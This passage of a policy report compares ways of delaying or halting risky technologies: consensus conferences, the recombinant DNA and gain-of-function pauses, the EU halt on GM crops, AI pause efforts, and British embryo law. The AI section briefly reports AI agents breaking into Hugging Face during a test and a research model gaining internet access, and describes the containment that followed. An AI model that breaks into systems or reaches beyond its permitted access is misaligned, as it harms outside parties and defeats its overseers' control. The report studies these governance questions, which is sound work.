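By then several European parliaments had assessment offices, many inspired by OTA. The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the mid-1980s, differed most from the American model. At its consensus conferences, a panel of around 15 members of the public questioned the experts and wrote the report.

The organisers chose the panel from volunteers. They looked for a mix of ages, occupations and backgrounds, and left out people with a professional stake in the subject. The panel spent two weekends learning about the technology, deciding what to ask and helping to choose the experts. It then heard and questioned the experts at a public conference lasting several days, and wrote conclusions that all its members could accept. The board sent the conclusions to politicians and the press.

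This procedure partly answers Sclove's objection, because ordinary citizens make the value judgments in public. He recommended something similar for any new American office. OTA wanted its panels to disagree so that Congress would see the whole range of views, while the Danish panels had to find a position they could share. A shared position is easier for a parliament to act on, but it can hide how strongly people differ.

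The first Danish conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a national biotechnology research programme, and accounts of the conferences often partly credit the panel. If they are right, this is a better example of early influence than anything OTA did with lie detectors or vaccines, because farmers could not yet buy such animals and the decision affected which research received public money. But Denmark had passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, so parliament may already have been inclined to restrict such research.

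In 1998, Simon Joss published a study of how the conferences had affected the Danish parliament and public debate. He found several kinds of impact, and it was easier to show that a conference had informed discussion than that it had produced a particular law. European assessment institutes later drew a similar distinction in a joint project, *Technology Assessment: Methods and Impacts* (TAMI), which divided impact into raising knowledge, forming attitudes and opinions, and prompting action.

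An assessment passes the test of early influence only if it led to action that changed the product, its timing or whether it existed at all. No one has shown that OTA's transport study met that standard, even if it left members of Congress much better informed. The TAMI categories are fairer to assessment offices, whose job is to inform, but they also make success easier to claim, because almost any competent report adds to somebody's knowledge.

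### Assessment since OTA, and frontier AI

In 2002, Congress began to rebuild some of the capacity it had lost with OTA by paying for a trial assessment at GAO. GAO consulted 35 outside experts on the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. In 2019, GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with plans to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Critics doubt that an agency built around audits will offer as many policy options as OTA did. In April 2025, when millions of people were already using generative AI, GAO published an assessment of its environmental and human effects. The assessment was difficult partly because developers disclosed little about how much energy and water their systems used.

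Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive OTA largely by funding it. The House voted $6 million to do so in its 2020 budget bill, but the final law did not include the money. More reports might not help much, though. A 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center identified the main problem as the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. The number of committee staff, who would have to read an assessment and turn it into a bill, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015.

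For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to an OTA study is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and about 100 experts contribute. Like OTA's studies, it leaves policy to politicians, but it takes less time to produce. An OTA study usually went to a committee that had asked for it and could write a bill, while the AI report goes to all its backing governments at the same time, and none of them has to make a decision when they receive it.

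The AI report is also written with less access to information than OTA had. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. Nobody working on the AI report can compel a developer to disclose anything, so it relies heavily on published research and on what companies choose to disclose, much of it about models already on the market. The law barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities. Government bodies that test AI models, such as the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have no such restriction, and when developers give them access before release, they can learn things that are not in the published evidence.

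## Moratoria on research and on products

A moratorium can stop work, whereas an assessment office can only advise a parliament to wait. It suits the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma because people can agree to stop before they know what rules they want. But it delays useful work along with dangerous work, so many of the people it binds have a reason to break it or end it early.

### Recombinant DNA

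In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. The following year Herbert Boyer described at a conference a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace (2015) reconstructs these events and asks what they achieved.

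The committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy) that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or that combined resistances not found together in nature.
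2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted there was hardly any experimental evidence of danger. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg explains that he later disliked the word "moratorium" because most recombinant DNA work could continue.

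Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested. But everyone complied, according to Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The committee had kept its list short partly to make compliance more likely.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

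| Risk | Typical experiment | Precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
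| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were a new idea, based on the reasoning that an accident would do much less harm if the organism could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still deferred a few experiments they thought no existing laboratory could contain, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Most of the work resumed after a halt of about seven months.

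In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* had to meet both a physical containment standard, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3 (Singer 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). P4 required an isolated, specially built facility. For EK2, researchers had to show that the foreign DNA would survive outside special laboratory conditions in no more than one bacterium in 100 million. EK3 required further tests in animals, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted a system for that level. The NIH also barred six classes of experiment, including any release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

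Although the guidelines were not law, they applied to the NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded, according to an NIH press release (1976). *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies then imposed them on research they funded, and that most companies followed them voluntarily. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were weakening by the spring of 1976. They lasted until the NIH, as a funder, could take over, but perhaps would not have lasted much longer.

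Relaxing the rules proved harder than writing them. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months, but the NIH had not laid down a procedure for changing them. Hearings, lawsuits and an environmental review followed, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. The NIH then moved quickly. In 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on anyone.

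### What the 1974 halt achieved

In 1974 the scientists had no standard way to estimate the risk, so they argued from intuition, imagined accidents and evolutionary theory. Fredrickson regretted that they had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Self-interest also affected their judgment. Several of those involved noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

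The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time.

The episode delayed some experiments, led biologists to develop weakened bacteria, and taught basic safety to people who had come from disciplines where nobody handled microbes. It is much less clear whether the episode would have prevented a disaster. The weakened *E. coli* were hardier than their designers believed. Grace also points out that halving the rate of escapes helps much less against an extreme danger. If an organism would otherwise escape about once a month, halving that rate halves the harm from a mild stomach bug, but it postpones a civilisation-ending plague by only a month.

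Without the halt, the law might have become stricter. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and one proposal was a total moratorium. None of them passed, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban. Fredrickson credits scientists' appeals to Congress for the bills' failure, while Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products made politicians lose interest. Asilomar probably helped by showing that scientists were already regulating their own work, as many of them had openly hoped it would.

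Asilomar is criticised mainly for its narrow scope. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the scientists reduced the question to the risks they knew best, above all accidental escape from a laboratory. The organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and the participants barely discussed ecology or what would happen when companies released modified organisms on purpose. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. That focus probably does explain why the participants could agree, but it left the other subjects unresolved, and some of them came up again when companies began to sell modified crops.

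### Viruses that spread more easily

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how flu spreads between people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of the known human cases had been fatal. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on work that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

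The signatories wanted time "to find the best solutions", a loose condition, and they judged for themselves when they had met it. In October 2012 three leading members of the group, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that the work should restart, and in January 2013 the whole group agreed. According to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013), Ron Fouchier took this as a sign that 40 of the world's leading flu experts thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Their agreement is weak evidence that they did, because many of the experts wanted to do this research.

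The pause did give the NIH time to consult on new funding rules. From February 2013, the US health department funded such experiments only if they met seven criteria. One was that the new virus could also arise naturally, since there is little point in studying a pandemic virus that would exist only in a laboratory.

Accidents at US federal laboratories prompted a broader halt in 2014. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but in October the government stopped funding projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public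 health or national security. *Nature* reported in 2017 that the pause had initially covered 21 projects and that the NIH let ten of them go ahead.

The government took more than three years to produce its policy, and lifted the pause in December 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). Experts generally welcomed the decision, though some told CIDRAP that the new framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause only ever applied to people who needed federal money.

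The government halted this research again on 5 May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Officials had 120 days to write a better policy, and researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). A 2024 policy on the same kind of research was due to start the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had therefore just prepared for rules that the government now intended to replace.

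The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late. It makes part of the pause permanent, on the ground that some experiments are never worth the risk. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or weakening a vaccine's effect, that can bring research under the ban if it could also seriously harm society. Researchers whose work might lead to one of these outcomes must assess its risks and submit to further review. Projects that the NIH suspended in June 2025 stay suspended until the agencies finish their detailed guidance, so a halt with a four-month deadline had already lasted more than a year for some laboratories. Infectious disease experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts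 Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

### Human genes that pass to children

In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other biologists proposed a worldwide moratorium on making heritable changes to human DNA. CRISPR, a new gene-editing method, had made such changes far cheaper and easier. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

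The statement did not specify who would measure the consensus, and enforcement depended on each country's laws. In the United States, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration that same month from considering trial applications, and has renewed the ban every year since. China had official guidance against implanting edited embryos, but no specific criminal penalty.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none alerted the authorities. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

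A voluntary norm had restrained nearly everyone in the field, but one person with access to a fertility clinic broke it. Legal controls seem to have worked better afterwards. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to be used in a pregnancy, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead.

In May 2025 three bodies representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. A fixed term makes clear when the halt ends, which the 2015 condition did not, but it doesn't address private funding. Later that year Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. It promised not to use the technique in patients unless its research showed it was safe, so for now the company itself decides whether it has met that condition.

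### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU halted approvals of genetically modified crops for more than five years after October 1998 without passing a law to do so. Companies needed approval before they could sell such a crop, and the member states voted on each application. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block applications until the EU had rules on labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. With a few allies they had enough votes to prevent a majority, and the European Commission chose not to use its power to approve the crops anyway.

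In 2003 the EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for. The rules applied from April 2004, and in May 2004 the Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay" to applications. It also ruled against bans that several countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe, and it accepted that the EU could require approval before sale. The EU had little left to undo after the ruling because the general moratorium had already ended.

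The halt's effects continued after it ended. A 2015 directive lets EU member states ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them soon used it. Farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90% of maize and soya was genetically modified by 2015. BASF, a German chemical company, announced in 2012 that it would move its plant science headquarters to North Carolina and stop developing modified crops solely for the European market. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strictest rules.

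This is an unusually clear case of a halt changing which products reached the market, with a documented cause and a comparable market that had no halt. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because European shoppers and supermarkets had also turned against genetically modified food by 1999. The EU also kept importing large quantities of modified soya for animal feed, so the governments had much more influence over what European farmers grew than over what they fed their animals.

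### Blinding lasers and mirror life

Blinding lasers are one of the few weapons that governments banned before armies used them widely. By the mid-1990s the US military was developing several laser systems that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company had offered a portable one for sale at an arms fair. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. The US government dropped its opposition in September 1995, and in October a conference in Vienna adopted the ban as a protocol to the UN convention on inhumane weapons. The US Army cancelled one of its systems at about the same time.

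Countries that join the protocol may not use, or transfer to anyone, a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently. They may still use lasers to find targets, measure distances or disable equipment, even if this sometimes blinds someone by accident. The protocol came into force in 1998 and has no inspections. More than 100 countries have joined it, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. The cancellation of the American system is good evidence that the campaign had an effect, though armies may also have found such weapons less useful than their developers hoped.

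Biologists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Proteins and DNA can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that a bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators and spread through people, animals and plants. They thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and they asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the work. They still supported research on individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. It is harder to decide where research between these two points should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, would help chemists produce such drugs but would also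 bring a mirror cell much closer. Few laboratories could attempt this work and no company yet depends on it, so a halt would be far less disruptive now than after someone had built the ribosome.

### Why some halts held

A narrow target helps because people can tell when someone has broken the rule and can carry on with most of what they want to do. The 1974 letter and the laser protocol both had narrow targets, as does the rule in Britain and elsewhere that researchers may not grow a human embryo for more than 14 days. "Gain-of-function", by contrast, can mean any new or enhanced property in an organism, and Epstein thinks this ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade. But part of the apparent success of narrow halts comes from restricting less, so their record is a poor guide to whether people would obey a broad one.

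Researchers in a small group can watch each other, and molecular biologists in 1974 and flu researchers in 2012 mostly knew who could do the halted experiments. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that scientists would find a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure have grown. Whether a halt holds also depends on how many people it takes to break it. He Jiankui needed only a small team to create gene-edited babies, and their births cannot be undone.

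A moratorium can hold even over a large or unwilling group if those imposing it control something the group needs. Companies were eager to sell genetically modified crops in Europe, but governments controlled access to the market, and the halt lasted for years. The NIH had similar leverage over American biologists because most of them needed its grants, and armies were practically the only buyers for blinding lasers. This leverage fails when people can find funding or customers elsewhere, as biologists with private investors can.

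A pause also needs a condition for ending that outsiders can check. The EU's condition was a labelling law, and anyone could see whether it had one. "Broad societal consensus" is too vague, because the two sides can always disagree about whether it has been reached. Even a clear condition may take a long time to meet, as American virologists found when they waited for the government to write its policies. A permanent ban needs no such condition, but people accept one only if they are fairly sure they will never want what it prohibits.

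### Halts in AI

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

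No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter. Within six months Anthropic had released Claude 2, Meta had released Llama 2, and Musk had launched an AI company. None of the models released in that time clearly surpassed GPT-4, so strictly speaking their makers had not defied the letter. But Google was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, though he did not present this as a concession to the letter.

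The organisers had none of the advantages that helped earlier halts. Their letter gave no measure of "more powerful", the companies were competing fiercely, and nobody who paid for the training or bought the products had joined in. Italy's data protection authority had more success that spring with a narrower demand. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, until it had added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. This was not a premarket halt, because millions of people were already using ChatGPT, but the authority had legal power over the product and could set the conditions for ending the suspension.

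OpenAI has since halted some of its own work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. A month earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had called the break-in a "warning shot". The timing suggests that the break-in prompted the pause.

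OpenAI's other pause covered more of its work. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

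These pauses held because one company controlled everything it wanted to stop. The September pause had a clear trigger, and OpenAI changed how it trains models afterwards, which is more than the 2023 letter achieved. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume, as the flu researchers had in 2013. The company could also have cut off internet access without pausing, so it is hard to tell how much the pause itself contributed.

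The US government has suspended particular Anthropic models, but halting a whole line of AI research would probably need a new law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to do this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the definitions would cover systems people already use. If so, the bill is broad, and many companies and customers have reason to oppose it.

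In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Few companies can train frontier models, so regulators would at least know which ones to watch. But developers already use AI to write much of the code for new models, so lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement keeps such use legal. The ban would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and it would not bind laboratories in other countries.

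## Britain's legal limits and licences for embryo technologies

Britain's ban on growing a human embryo for more than 14 days is a permanent halt, and the licence researchers need for any work on embryos is a form of approval. Both came out of a public inquiry that served much the same purpose as a technology assessment. The law also lets Parliament lift one of the law's bans, and Parliament did so in 2015 to allow mitochondrial donation, a treatment meant to stop mothers passing on a group of severe diseases.

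### The Warnock inquiry and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in Britain in 1978. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* recounts that the public was excited at first and then grew more critical. Clinics had embryos left over, and some people opposed any research on them, while others wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

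The committee refused to say when human life begins, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, it instead asked how late in development researchers could justifiably destroy an embryo. Its 1984 report proposed allowing licensed research until 14 days after fertilisation, a limit that an American government board had suggested in 1979. At about day 15 an embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells from which the body starts to take shape, and after that it can no longer split into twins. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* credits much of this scientific reasoning to Anne McLaren, an embryologist on the committee.

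The committee could have defended other stopping points. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. It could also have set a standard of judgement, such as stopping before an embryo might feel pain, but researchers and inspectors would then have had to argue over each case. Warnock preferred a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", a remark that BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes. Fourteen days also seemed more than enough at a time when scientists struggled to keep embryos alive in the laboratory, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

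In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College then set up a voluntary licensing body, which oversaw IVF and embryo research until Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act makes it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, not counting time spent frozen. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, points out that this is strictly a primitive streak rule. The limit is therefore a little less simple than Warnock's remark suggests, since researchers have to check the embryo's development as well as count the days.

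The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which opened in 1991 and was the first regulator of its kind in the world. It licenses and inspects fertility clinics, and each research project that uses human embryos needs its approval. Most of its members are neither doctors nor scientists. Ruth Deech, a former chairwoman, recalled in a Lords debate in June 2026 that members had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress.

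Inspections depend more on judgement than the 14-day limit does. In the same debate (Hansard, 2026), the fertility specialist Robert Winston said that inspectors had called his research laboratory the best they had ever visited, then gave it a terrible review a year later, even though the laboratory had changed nothing they had praised. He has an obvious interest in the story, but there could be no such dispute about how many days an embryo had been growing.

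For 26 years after the Act, the limit stopped no experiments, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. In 2016, teams in the United States and Britain grew embryos almost to the limit and ended their experiments by day 14. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that British law bound only the British team, while the American team followed an international norm. Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research now has some version of the 14-day rule, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

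The limit's main early effect was probably political. It gave MPs who were uneasy about embryo research a reason to allow some of it, and in April 1990 the Commons voted to do so by 364 to 193. Germany's parliament banned such research in the same year. The 1985 vote makes it plausible that British MPs would have done the same without the limit, though nobody can show this.

### Lifting the ban on mitochondrial donation

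Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. Many women carry a mixture of healthy and faulty copies, and doctors can test their IVF embryos and pick one with few faulty copies. Testing doesn't help a woman whose copies are all faulty, because every embryo she produces will inherit the fault.

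Mitochondrial donation gives these women another option. British doctors use a method called pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child inherits nearly all its genes from its parents and a few dozen mitochondrial genes from the donor. In spindle transfer, a related method, embryologists move the mother's chromosomes into the donor's egg before fertilising it.

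British law prohibited both methods in treatment because it barred clinics from putting an embryo with altered DNA into a woman. When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it kept the ban but let ministers propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, which both Houses would have to approve. Researchers could still work on the methods under an HFEA research licence, as a team in Newcastle had been doing since 2005.

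The government asked the HFEA to review the science, and an expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time the panel found no evidence that the methods were unsafe, but it also listed experiments it wanted done first. The HFEA consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a survey, open meetings and a questionnaire, and in March 2013 it told ministers that it had found general support for allowing the treatment under strict regulation. The government then consulted on draft regulations. In February 2015 the Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

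Clinics still needed the HFEA's permission after the vote. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review and in December 2016 approved what BioNews, a newsletter on fertility and genetics, calls "cautious clinical use". According to BioEdge, a clinic first had to show that it had suitable staff, experience and equipment, then apply separately for each patient. Newcastle Fertility Centre received a licence in March 2017 and is still the only clinic with one. It may offer the treatment only to women who are unlikely to benefit from embryo testing, and it must offer them close monitoring during pregnancy and follow-up of their children.

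The reviews also affected the technique. The Newcastle team had developed pronuclear transfer on abnormally fertilised eggs, which clinics cannot use in treatment, and in 2011 the panel asked for tests on normally fertilised ones. These tolerated the procedure badly. The researchers solved this by moving the DNA several hours earlier, soon after fertilisation, and published the new method in 2016. A careful team would probably have run this test anyway before treating anyone, but the panel had asked for it in writing, the design changed as a result, and the clinic could not open until the panel was satisfied. This is better evidence of early influence than exists for most premarket tools.

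### The births reported in 2025

*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to the 196 women referred to the Newcastle service. Its specialists saw 163 of them. Many went no further, often because they had come for information or wanted to wait, and the clinic offered embryo testing to 36 instead. It applied to the HFEA on behalf of 36 others. The HFEA had approved 32 of these applications and was still considering four.

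Newcastle Hospitals, the health service trust that runs the clinic, reported pregnancies in 8 of the 22 patients who had pronuclear transfer (36%) and in 16 of the 39 who had embryo testing (41%). According to BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation*, the clinic used eggs from 19 women for pronuclear transfer. Seven of the women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another was still pregnant.

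All eight children were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up between 5% and 20% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood and urine, well below the level likely to cause disease. Four of the seven mothers had almost no healthy mitochondrial DNA, so without the donor their children would have inherited only faulty copies. That makes it fairly certain that the treatment caused the reduction. But doctors could only sample easily reached tissues, and levels in the heart or brain may differ.

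Three children later had health problems. One had a urinary infection, and another had brief seizures that stopped without treatment after three months. A third had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. That child's mother had had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy, and IVF slightly raises the risk of heart defects, so McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether mitochondrial donation had contributed. The clinic now arranges a heart check at three to six months for every child born after the treatment.

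### The birth in Mexico

A boy conceived by spindle transfer was already nearly a year old when Newcastle got its licence. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, had treated the boy's mother, a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease that destroys the nervous system. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to her in Mexico, where he said there were no rules against it. The boy was born in April 2016, and the public learned of him that September.

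The team made five embryos, of which one was suitable. About 2% to 9% of the boy's mitochondrial DNA was faulty, depending on the tissue, which is within the range of the later British results. Judging by this one child, the longer British process did not produce a better outcome.

Britain's licensing system produced much better information than Zhang's work did. Nobody outside Zhang's team had reviewed its plan in the way the HFEA's panel reviewed Newcastle's, and the parents declined further testing of their son unless he needed it medically. Newcastle has reported how many women it treated and how many became pregnant, so other patients can estimate their chances, which they couldn't do from a single announced success. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

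### Too slow, too permissive or too local

Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, counted 17 years of debate before mitochondrial donation became legal. For most of that time, the scientists did not have a method ready for patients, and they did not publish the version they later used until 2016. The regulator then took less than a year to license it, though even a short delay can end the chance of having a child for women in their late thirties.

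Progress was slower after the licence. BioEdge reported that the Newcastle team hoped to help 25 couples a year, but it treated only 22 patients in about eight years. The HFEA had approved 32 patients by May 2023 (HFEA, *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, 2023) and only 35 by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). The pandemic interrupted treatment, and many women chose embryo testing or decided to wait. Preparing an application for each patient must also take time, but no published figures separate this delay from the other causes.

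The HFEA approved every application it decided, which critics can cite as evidence that the system is too permissive. The clinic may have applied only for patients who clearly qualified. Even so, the approvals raise the question of whether a committee still needs to examine each application, or whether the conditions on the clinic's licence would be enough.

Critics also object that girls born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children, and that a woman can already have a healthy child with a donated egg. The treatment's extra benefit is a genetic link between mother and child. Parliament decided that this justified the risk, which is a judgement more data can't settle. The safety worry is easier to test. In a Greek trial of spindle transfer for infertility, one of six children was born with 30% to 60% of their mitochondrial DNA from the mother, a far higher share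 than in the embryo. The mothers in that trial did not have mitochondrial disease, so the increase did no harm, but a similar increase could harm a British child born through the treatment. This is a good reason to limit the treatment to women with no better option and to keep checking the children.

The HFEA cannot stop work abroad. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have also used these methods, mostly to treat infertility, a use British law does not allow. A strict national rule may send patients to countries with weaker ones, as Zhang's choice of Mexico suggests. Britain gave its patients less reason to travel by offering a legal route at home, and Australia passed a law allowing the treatment in 2022. The American team that stopped its embryo experiment in 2016 followed a limit that no British regulator could have imposed on it.

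### Proposals to extend the limit

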